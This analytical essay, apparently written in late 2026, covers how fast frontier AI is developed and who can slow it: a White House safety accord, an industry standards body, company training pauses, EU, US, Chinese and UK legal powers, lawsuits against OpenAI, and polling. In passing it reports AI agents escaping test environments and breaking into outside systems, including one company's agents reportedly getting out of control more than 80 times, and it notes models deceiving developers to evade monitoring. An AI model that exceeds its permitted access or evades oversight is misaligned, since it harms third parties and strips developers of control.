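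During the dispute, Trump also threatened to use criminal and regulatory power. His administration had banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks in June, so developers had reason to take the threat seriously even if nothing came of it.

On 29 September, Trump brought the companies' leaders to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord's name follows an order Trump signed that day telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

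The text takes up about one page. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
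3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The accord acknowledges that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". He compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). He also told journalists that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported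 building data centres faster.

The four layers are sensible, and the first would have addressed one of the failures behind the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's failure to monitor every test run. But they are weaker than they look. An auditor who visited once a year could apparently satisfy the third layer, although Amodei later said the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Meta's independent committee would be part of a board that Zuckerberg can replace. A company that ignored all four layers would be embarrassed but not fined.

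None of the layers limits how fast AI is developed. A developer could follow every one of them and still train its next model as soon as it had the chips. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball concludes that the United States will keep relying on self-regulation.

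The accord also put the companies in an odd legal position. The administration had refused them an antitrust exemption, yet it was now asking six competitors and suppliers to meet regularly and set common standards. A president's encouragement doesn't make such meetings lawful. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had kept surplus petrol off the market, despite their argument that federal officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The court held that only Congress could grant immunity. The regular meetings are probably legally safe if they stick to tests and audits, but they would become risky as soon as someone proposed a joint delay.

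The day after the signing, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) became public. The FTC enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, and it can demand internal documents before accusing anyone. It can also challenge an invitation to collude that no rival accepted, which private plaintiffs generally can't do under the Sherman Act. In 2006, it brought a case against a publisher of advertising inserts whose chief executive had used a call with investors to signal that his company would stop a price war if its rival did. An inquiry gives a company's lawyers a reason to discourage talks with competitors, even though it isn't a finding that the company broke the law and may never lead to a lawsuit.

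### A standards authority without the government

The companies' own plan for common rules is older than Amodei's essay. *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (金融界, 2026) traces it to 14 July, when Hassabis proposed a US-led body for frontier AI modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

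Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted the government involved. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which also draws on The Information, reports that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public and private regulator. The order stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. So an elected administration was at least considering a public check, and two chief executives helped to stop it by objecting, without a formal veto.

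According to the reports, the authority would do four main things:

- support testing by third parties before a model's release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- turn the laboratories' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices;
- set qualifications for the people who audit models and laboratories.

Its working group was still debating whether it should also test models itself. CAISI, the federal testing centre, already does some of this testing, but some members doubt it has the resources. Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, is a candidate for chief executive. Names under discussion for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, although the companies had not formally approached everyone on their list.

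Stan notes that nobody has yet set out the authority's powers to enforce its rules against companies, and that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. Without penalties, the authority would have the same weakness as the accord. It might still be useful if customers, insurers or courts treated its standards as the minimum for a careful developer.

Membership is the other difficulty. The three founders expect to leave Meta and most developers of open models out of the first round of assessments, unless their models reach a threshold that the authority would set. Without them, a strict standard would slow only the companies that wrote it. But including them would let three companies judge their competitors' products, and some people in the industry already worry that the authority will become a barrier to open-model developers. The steel-pipe case is a warning about how courts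 treat companies that judge their competitors' products. A 2004 law gives standards bodies some protection from triple damages if they are open and balance the interests involved, but it doesn't cover the companies that take part.

Like the accord, the authority would affect the pace of development only indirectly. A demanding test could delay one release by weeks, but nothing in the published plans would stop a company from training a larger model in the meantime.

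### What had changed by December

Anthropic made the clearest change, without a waiver or a law. On 30 November, in his second essay, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and is meant mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

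Parekh lists other measures Anthropic has taken. It has stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. More than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior people working on capabilities, are joining the dozens who had already moved to safety and security. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though safety researchers can use it immediately. Anthropic calls these measures experiments, so it can end them.

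The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. If a company trained such a model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would cover about a sixth of the cycle. A 90-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research until its successor was ready, slowing self-improvement far more. His proposed law would let testers block internal training as well as releases, which goes further than the power over deployment he supported in June.

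Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors didn't appear to think six weeks would ruin the company.

OpenAI's record is more mixed. It paused training in September and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Basu reports that Altman put off the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it also released GPT-6 Astra in September, Sol and Luna soon after the pause began, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On the day of the accord, it was presenting a new personal assistant and other products meant to work more independently. In China, Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro available for download on 4 November.

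These releases are poor evidence that the call for a slowdown failed, because companies had probably done much of the training before September. The effects of a training delay in November would appear in 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of improvement by October, which suggests that development was still quick a month after Amodei's essay. But METR was comparing against a period that ended a year earlier, so its estimate can't show whether Anthropic had sped up or slowed down since 12 September. To find out, METR would need to repeat the measurement through the spring.

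### Who could have said no

Trump could block a protected agreement by doing nothing, since the strongest existing waiver needs his officials to sponsor it. Congress could also block one by passing neither an exemption nor a limit of its own. That could change, because the balance of power in Washington will shift after November's midterm elections, and Lotz describes growing calls for restrictions. The subscribers and the FTC can't forbid a slowdown in advance, but they can make it expensive if it isn't legally protected.

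Any developer near the frontier could also block a joint slowdown by refusing to take part. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had less reason to wait if Zuckerberg kept going, and all of them had less reason to wait if Chinese companies did. The Trump administration took a small step on China in September by moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The two governments could use a hotline to tell each other about accidents, but not to verify that a laboratory had slowed down.

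A company could slow down on its own without any of these people's consent, but it could not make its rivals follow. Zuckerberg, Musk and Google's founders had the votes to order a slowdown, and Altman and Amodei could order one if their boards agreed. Antitrust law permitted it, Sacks had said he supported it, and Anthropic and OpenAI both did it for weeks at a time.

Amodei's supporters can read the episode as a coordination failure: the companies sincerely wanted to slow down but couldn't get the protection they needed. This reading assumes that a joint slowdown was worth much more than the separate slowdowns that were still possible, and that the companies would have accepted a costly limit if Washington had allowed it. The race models support the first assumption. Nobody tested the second, because Trump refused before the companies had to name a limit.

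Trent writes that slowing the frontier sounds like statesmanship but "functions like a moat", protecting the companies that are already ahead. After November, this view holds only if Anthropic's six-week delay and its pause on general releases did it little harm, or if looking responsible was worth more to it than the lost time. That is possible for a company that had just sold shares to the public. But a company that only wanted a moat would have had little reason to delay its own next model while its competitors remained free to train theirs.

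Trump's supporters can say that an elected president stopped a cartel and got better safety controls from the same companies. That argument depends on the companies keeping promises nobody can enforce. It also depends on counting his refusal as a decision about how fast AI should advance, although the accord he signed leaves that decision to the companies.

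## What governments and courts can do to delay or stop a model

The White House Accord created no legal duties, but frontier developers already had some under other laws. Those laws give public bodies three kinds of power:

- A power to be told obliges a company to publish documents, report incidents or answer questions.
- A power to delay makes the company wait for a fixed period or until officials finish a review.
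- A power to stop lets officials or a judge forbid a step, or make the company undo it.

Notifying governments is useful because officials can't object to a training run they haven't heard of. But it leaves the decision with the company, and most of the AI law that democracies had passed by December 2026 requires no more than notification.

| Law or policy | Power | Stage it reaches | Maximum penalty | Use so far |
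|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | To be told, and to stop | Notice during training; restrictions on the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California's SB 53 | To be told | Internal use and release | $1 million per violation | Developers publish safety frameworks |
| New York's RAISE Act | To be told | Much the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | In force from 1 January 2027 |
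| US federal testing | To be told, if the company agrees | Before release | None | Voluntary tests |
| US export controls | To stop | Release | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
| China's registration rules | To delay and to stop | Public release in China | Suspension of the service | Routine |
| China's draft export controls | To be told now; to delay or stop later | Deployment abroad | Not yet final | Advance registration |
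| UK policy | To be told, if the company agrees | Mostly before release | None | Voluntary tests |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold that today's frontier models exceed. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a developer must notify the Commission when it knows it is building such a model, so officials can learn about it before training ends. The developer must also assess and reduce the largest risks, which Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

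Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and test a model itself. Under Article 93, it can also ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing so, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any commitments the developer offers binding.

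The European Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. Under Article 101, a company with a worldwide turnover of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion, but it might decide to pay if it expected to earn much more from the model.

The EU AI Act doesn't make a developer wait for approval before releasing a model. The Commission can evaluate a model before release, but an unfinished evaluation doesn't suspend the launch (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

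The first test of these powers concerns the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By early December the Commission was preparing full investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission had not yet fined either company or restricted a model.

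The companies have a serious legal defence. Both break-ins happened during tests, and the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, doesn't apply to "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is plausible for a company whose other models are already on sale in Europe, but it stretches the wording of the exemption.

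If the exemption covers these tests, the EU can control what Europeans buy but not the work that led to the most serious known incident. The exemption might not cover internal deployment, because a company whose staff use a model in their work is arguably no longer just testing it. However, the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service refers to a company's own use "in the Union", so OpenAI could perhaps avoid the question by letting only its staff in the United States use a new model.

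### American states and Washington

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that includes a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that clearly covers models the public can't yet use.

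Under SB 53, California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons. The law does not let the state reject a framework as too weak or hold back a model. Developers must also report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but not in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI could therefore have argued that SB 53 did not require it to report the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody.

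New York's RAISE Act creates an office to oversee developers and will require them to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original version would have forbidden a company to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's.

In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act to make companies report very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order in January 2025. Federal testing is now voluntary, and Kornbluh describes the latest version as secret. The government has renamed its testing centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but hasn't given it the power to refuse a model.

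Yet the federal government has stopped a release, which California and the EU have not done. In June it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks under export controls, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Such an order can take effect at once. But the law sets no safety test for frontier models, so a developer can't know in advance what would get its model banned, or what it would have to fix to get the ban lifted. Courts also have limited power to review export decisions, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a president had used the law to stop a dangerous model or to punish a company he disliked.

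Trump has also tried to weaken state regulation of AI. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told officials to look for ways to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can override. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The order can still discourage a state from passing a stricter law, because it would have to expect a lawsuit.

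### China and Britain

China has the clearest power to delay a model. Under rules from 2023, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering it to the public. Hundreds of services have gone through this process, which can take months. Officials can also suspend a service that breaks the rules.

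China's rules mostly concern political control and harmful content. The government's testing standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions to check for such things as subversion, discrimination and false information. Officials would learn little from it about whether a swarm of agents might escape from a test environment. The rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they don't regulate research or training. But officials can pressure a company without relying on a published rule. In 2020, for example, they halted the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before it was due. They could probably stop a training run too, though nobody outside the government could make them justify the decision.

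On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The final rules could let Beijing delay the release of a model's weights, which would slow the spread of Chinese models abroad without slowing their development at home.

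Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers and can't order them to cooperate. Ministers can block the takeover of a British AI company on national security grounds, but that power covers only who owns the company. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree international principles first.

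Burnham set out his plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the Prime Minister's Office. Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The disclosure part could give governments the right to be told about risks and incidents. Independent checks could let governments delay a model if countries made the checks compulsory, but the proposal doesn't yet set out any such power.

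The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement because the United States and China both belong to it. But its agreements aren't legally binding, and American support looks doubtful. Kornbluh reports that Trump, while visiting China, said the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

### Chips, contracts and building permits

Governments also influence the pace of AI through powers they hold for other reasons. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This limits how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, but it doesn't slow American companies and may help them, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers instead. The policy has also changed repeatedly. The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and decided in December to let Nvidia sell the more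 powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Smuggling weakens the controls further. Kornbluh accuses the Commerce Department of failing to act for a year on the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials have investigated over chips that may have reached China.

A government can refuse to buy a model that hasn't passed a test. That would give developers a reason to test more, especially if banks and hospitals copied the requirement. But a company can give up a government contract and carry on training. Governments can also use their purchasing power to push developers to be less cautious. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

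Building permits affect the earliest decision, which is how much computing power a company will have. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection and often its own generators, and a council, a utility regulator or an environmental agency can refuse any of them. From around 2021, a shortage of grid capacity kept most new data centres in the Dublin area from getting connections for years. Irish officials were worried about electricity, not AI, but the delay was far longer than any that an AI law has imposed on a developer.

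Local officials can't openly use permits to slow AI down. A council that refused a data centre because it feared superintelligence would probably lose in court, since planning law concerns things like noise, water and traffic. The company could also build elsewhere. Lacking a permit doesn't always stop a company either. In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines for its data centre for about a year before the county health department gave it a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company had argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. A refusal would affect future models much more than current ones, because a site refused a permit today might not have opened for two years.

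### California's case against OpenAI

In August, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced that he had subpoenaed the company for information on 29 September. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and he sued on 16 November.

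The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure not previously public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

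The complaint's title page cites two older laws rather than SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public. To win on deception, Bonta must show that OpenAI's promises about monitoring and containment were likely to mislead people. He doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on them or lost money. Deception is probably his best argument, because he can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

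His other claim is public nuisance, a doctrine that covers conduct such as polluting a river. Bonta must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public, and that its conduct was an important cause of the harm. OpenAI can answer that its agents attacked particular computers, and that the wider harm Bonta describes hasn't happened. California courts have stretched the doctrine before, in a case that local governments began in 2000. The courts held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because the companies had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. The companies didn't settle until 2019, for $305 million, so a nuisance case can take far longer than developing several generations of AI models.

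A judge can fine OpenAI up to $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, so the total would depend heavily on how the judge counted violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If OpenAI had misled a million customers and each customer counted as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion, although a judge could choose much less. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

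An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, matters more for the pace of development. A judge could require OpenAI to monitor every test run or let outsiders inspect its test environments, and could forbid certain tests until it did. Bonta could ask for a temporary order before the trial, but he would have to show that he was likely to win and that waiting would do more harm than the order. OpenAI could argue that its improvements since July make an order unnecessary, but the later incidents that Bonta lists undermine that argument.

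### The nonprofits' case and other requests for a halt

Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, as Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports. They include Public Citizen, a consumer group. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

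- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively;
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence;
- putting advanced AI into use when it could cause a catastrophe;
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers;
- deploying AI that its developers could lose control of.

The nonprofits use the same two legal theories as Bonta, but their case is harder to win. Private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by ruling that a medical association could sue after diverting staff time to oppose an insurer's policy. The nonprofits may be able to show a similar loss if they spent staff time on their normal mission and not just on preparing the lawsuit.

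Next they must show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. The fourth item on their list has the firmest basis because hacking is already a crime, although computer crime laws generally require intent and the companies will say they never intended their agents to break in. No statute bans recursive self-improvement or superintelligence, since the Sanders–Casar bill hasn't passed. For those practices the nonprofits rely mainly on the nuisance argument, and must persuade a judge that a future catastrophe is likely enough to act on now. They quote the executives' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of roughly a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These admissions are awkward for the companies, but an executive's guess doesn't prove that a specific model will cause harm.

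The companies can also argue that California's legislature has already dealt with frontier AI in SB 53 and chose disclosure over a ban. California courts won't use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has expressly allowed. SB 53 doesn't expressly allow anyone to build superintelligence, so this argument may not end the case. But judges can also decline to decide complicated questions of economic policy that they think belong to lawmakers.

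If the nonprofits won, the judge could issue an injunction but couldn't fine the companies or award damages. In theory, the order could halt frontier development at all five. It could cover their data centres in other states, because an injunction binds the company and not just its buildings in California, but no order would bind Chinese developers. A much narrower order seems more likely, such as a ban on running hacking tests on computers with any connection to the internet.

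Other states have made similar requests. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September it asked a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The state's attorney general argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The motion was still pending in mid-November (Claims Journal, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). Eight more states have since sued OpenAI and want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

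OpenAI responded to Florida's request by saying it had already paused training its most capable models. That pause began on 20 September, eight days before reports of Florida's filing, so the lawsuit didn't cause it. No court is known to have ordered a developer to stop or delay anything. A developer that paused under a court order would be safe from the claim in the subscribers' antitrust suit, because obeying a judge isn't an agreement between rivals.

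### The decisions nobody outside can stop

Public bodies have real control over release, one of the six decisions that determine the pace of development. China can refuse to register a model, the EU can demand that a developer withdraw one, and the US government has shown that it can ban one overnight. Public bodies also have some control over computing power, because a company can sign a contract for chips without permission but needs electricity to run them.

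No public body has an established legal power to stop a company from starting or continuing a training run because the model might be dangerous. The EU can learn that the run is happening, but the American government gave up that right in 2025. No law in the table sets a minimum time for safety testing. When a company lets its employees use a new model, California is entitled to a summary of the catastrophic risks but can't object to the decision.

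The gap is widest for AI that does AI research. A company can hand more of this work to its models every month without anyone's permission, and no law requires it to report how much faster its research has become. METR could estimate the acceleration at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. A judge in one of the pending cases could change this, as could a president willing to interpret an emergency power broadly. Until one of them does, each company decides how far its models may speed up the development of their successors.

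## What the public wants and whether it changes anything

No American official has an established power to stop a training run, but voters choose the lawmakers who could create one. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five national polls from 2026:

| Poll | Dates and sample | What the figure counts | All | Democrats | Republicans |
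|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October; 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September; 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Companies should stop or slow down | 55% | 68% | 41% |
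| Fox News | 23–26 January; 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |

The margins of error are 2.5 to 3.5 points for the full samples and larger for each party. Independents fell between the two parties in the polls that reported them separately.

Democrats are more worried, but most Republicans also said AI was moving too fast in all three polls that asked them about its pace. Republicans who wanted a slowdown were a minority only in the CBS News poll, which asked what companies should do. Some Republicans may dislike the pace but still not want American companies to slow down, perhaps because of China. The polls had different respondents, so they can't confirm this.

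### How the wording changes the answer

Fox asked about the use of AI, so someone tired of customer service chatbots could have said it was moving too quickly without having any view on frontier models. Fox also asked in January, months before the Hugging Face break-in. The difference between its 59% and the Economist's 71% in October may reflect a change in opinion or only a different question.

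The Quinnipiac and CBS News polls are easier to compare. Both asked adults what American AI companies should do and offered four similar choices:

| Answer | Quinnipiac | CBS News/YouGov |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 30% | 12% |
| Slow down | 47% | 43% |
| Keep the current pace | 14% | 37% |
| Go faster | 5% | 7% |

The share of respondents who favored stopping or slowing down differs by 22 points between the two polls, about five times the margin of error for the comparison. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems" and said companies would stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". CBS News asked about the speed of AI research and development in general, without giving a reason to slow down or saying when the slowdown would end. Someone who worries about superintelligence but wants medical AI to go ahead could reasonably have told Quinnipiac to stop and CBS News to keep the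 current pace. News may also have made some difference, because the public learned of OpenAI's second pause midway through Quinnipiac's interviews.

In both polls, a majority wanted AI development to go slower, few wanted it to go faster, and well under half wanted a total stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarizes its own results similarly.

None of the five questions mentioned the main arguments against slowing down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But most of the same people wanted slower development anyway, so they would hardly see that as a drawback. A harder test would be to ask whether they would accept a slowdown if China did not slow down too, or if it delayed a new medicine by a year.

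Americans seem to rank human control of AI above competition with China, although pollsters did not ask them to choose between the two. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

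Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 63% of respondents favoured pausing both AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Lawmakers can learn less from this result than it seems, because someone who objects only to data centres might have agreed.

### Opinion outside the United States

International surveys have mostly asked about people's hopes and worries about AI, not how fast it should be developed. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a median of 16% were more excited than concerned. Americans were among the most worried, with 50% more concerned than excited, while South Koreans were among the least, with 16%.

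A YouGov poll from January 2025 came closer to the question of pace. It found that 60% of British adults would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll, so a similar poll for a neutral client would be a useful check.

Pew's survey did not include China, but a 2024 Ipsos survey did. In it, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the general population. Some may also hesitate to criticise a technology their government promotes. Even if the figure is roughly right, people can like AI products and still want their government to agree to a joint slowdown. The survey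 does suggest that Beijing faces less public pressure than Washington to accept a limit.

### Whether people have thought about it

Polls often ask people about subjects they have barely considered. In early 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to correct for this by giving more than 3,600 registered voters a short briefing and the arguments for and against several AI laws before asking for their views. About four in five voters, and about three quarters of Republicans, then supported requiring AI systems that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use.

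So support for testing can survive exposure to the other side's arguments. But the participants read the material alone instead of debating it, and they considered systems used to decide things like who gets a loan, not how fast frontier AI should advance.

There is better evidence that opinion is stable. In September, 53% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That figure had hardly changed since March, although the Hugging Face break-in and the developers' call for a slowdown happened in between. If people's general view of AI depended mainly on the latest headlines, it should have changed more.

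Opinion about data centres also seems hard to shift. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, describes focus groups he ran in which some participants heard that data centres help to power satellite navigation and Netflix. They replied that those services already worked fine and asked why more data centres should be built (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

### How high AI ranks

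Even a stable opinion may not decide anyone's vote. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults, conducted on 8–12 October, in which 35% counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. The figure was 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for healthcare and 64% for the war with Iran.

Polling on the 3 November election gave both sides figures to cite. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found that AI was the main reason for 1% of votes, the lowest share of any issue on its list. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

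The two results are compatible because Cygnal's figure is for the issue that drove a person's vote, while the exit poll let voters call any number of issues major. Few people put AI above the cost of groceries when deciding how to vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that more voters in the exit poll cited corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war than AI, and that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear. The Center deserves credit for saying so, since it would like AI to have mattered.

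Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes the best case that the low figures understate AI's importance. In an NBC poll in October, only 3% named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, but voters' main worry about data centres was that they might raise electricity prices, and the cost of living was the top concern. A voter angry about a power bill could therefore have been voting partly on data centres, though not necessarily on how fast companies train AI models.

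### What the midterms decided

Democrats won control of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia with candidates who had taken a hard line on data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races in which campaigns ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies had run only two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the industry, but by its own account most of the advertisements linked technology companies to living costs or corruption, and a smaller number warned of AI's dangers.

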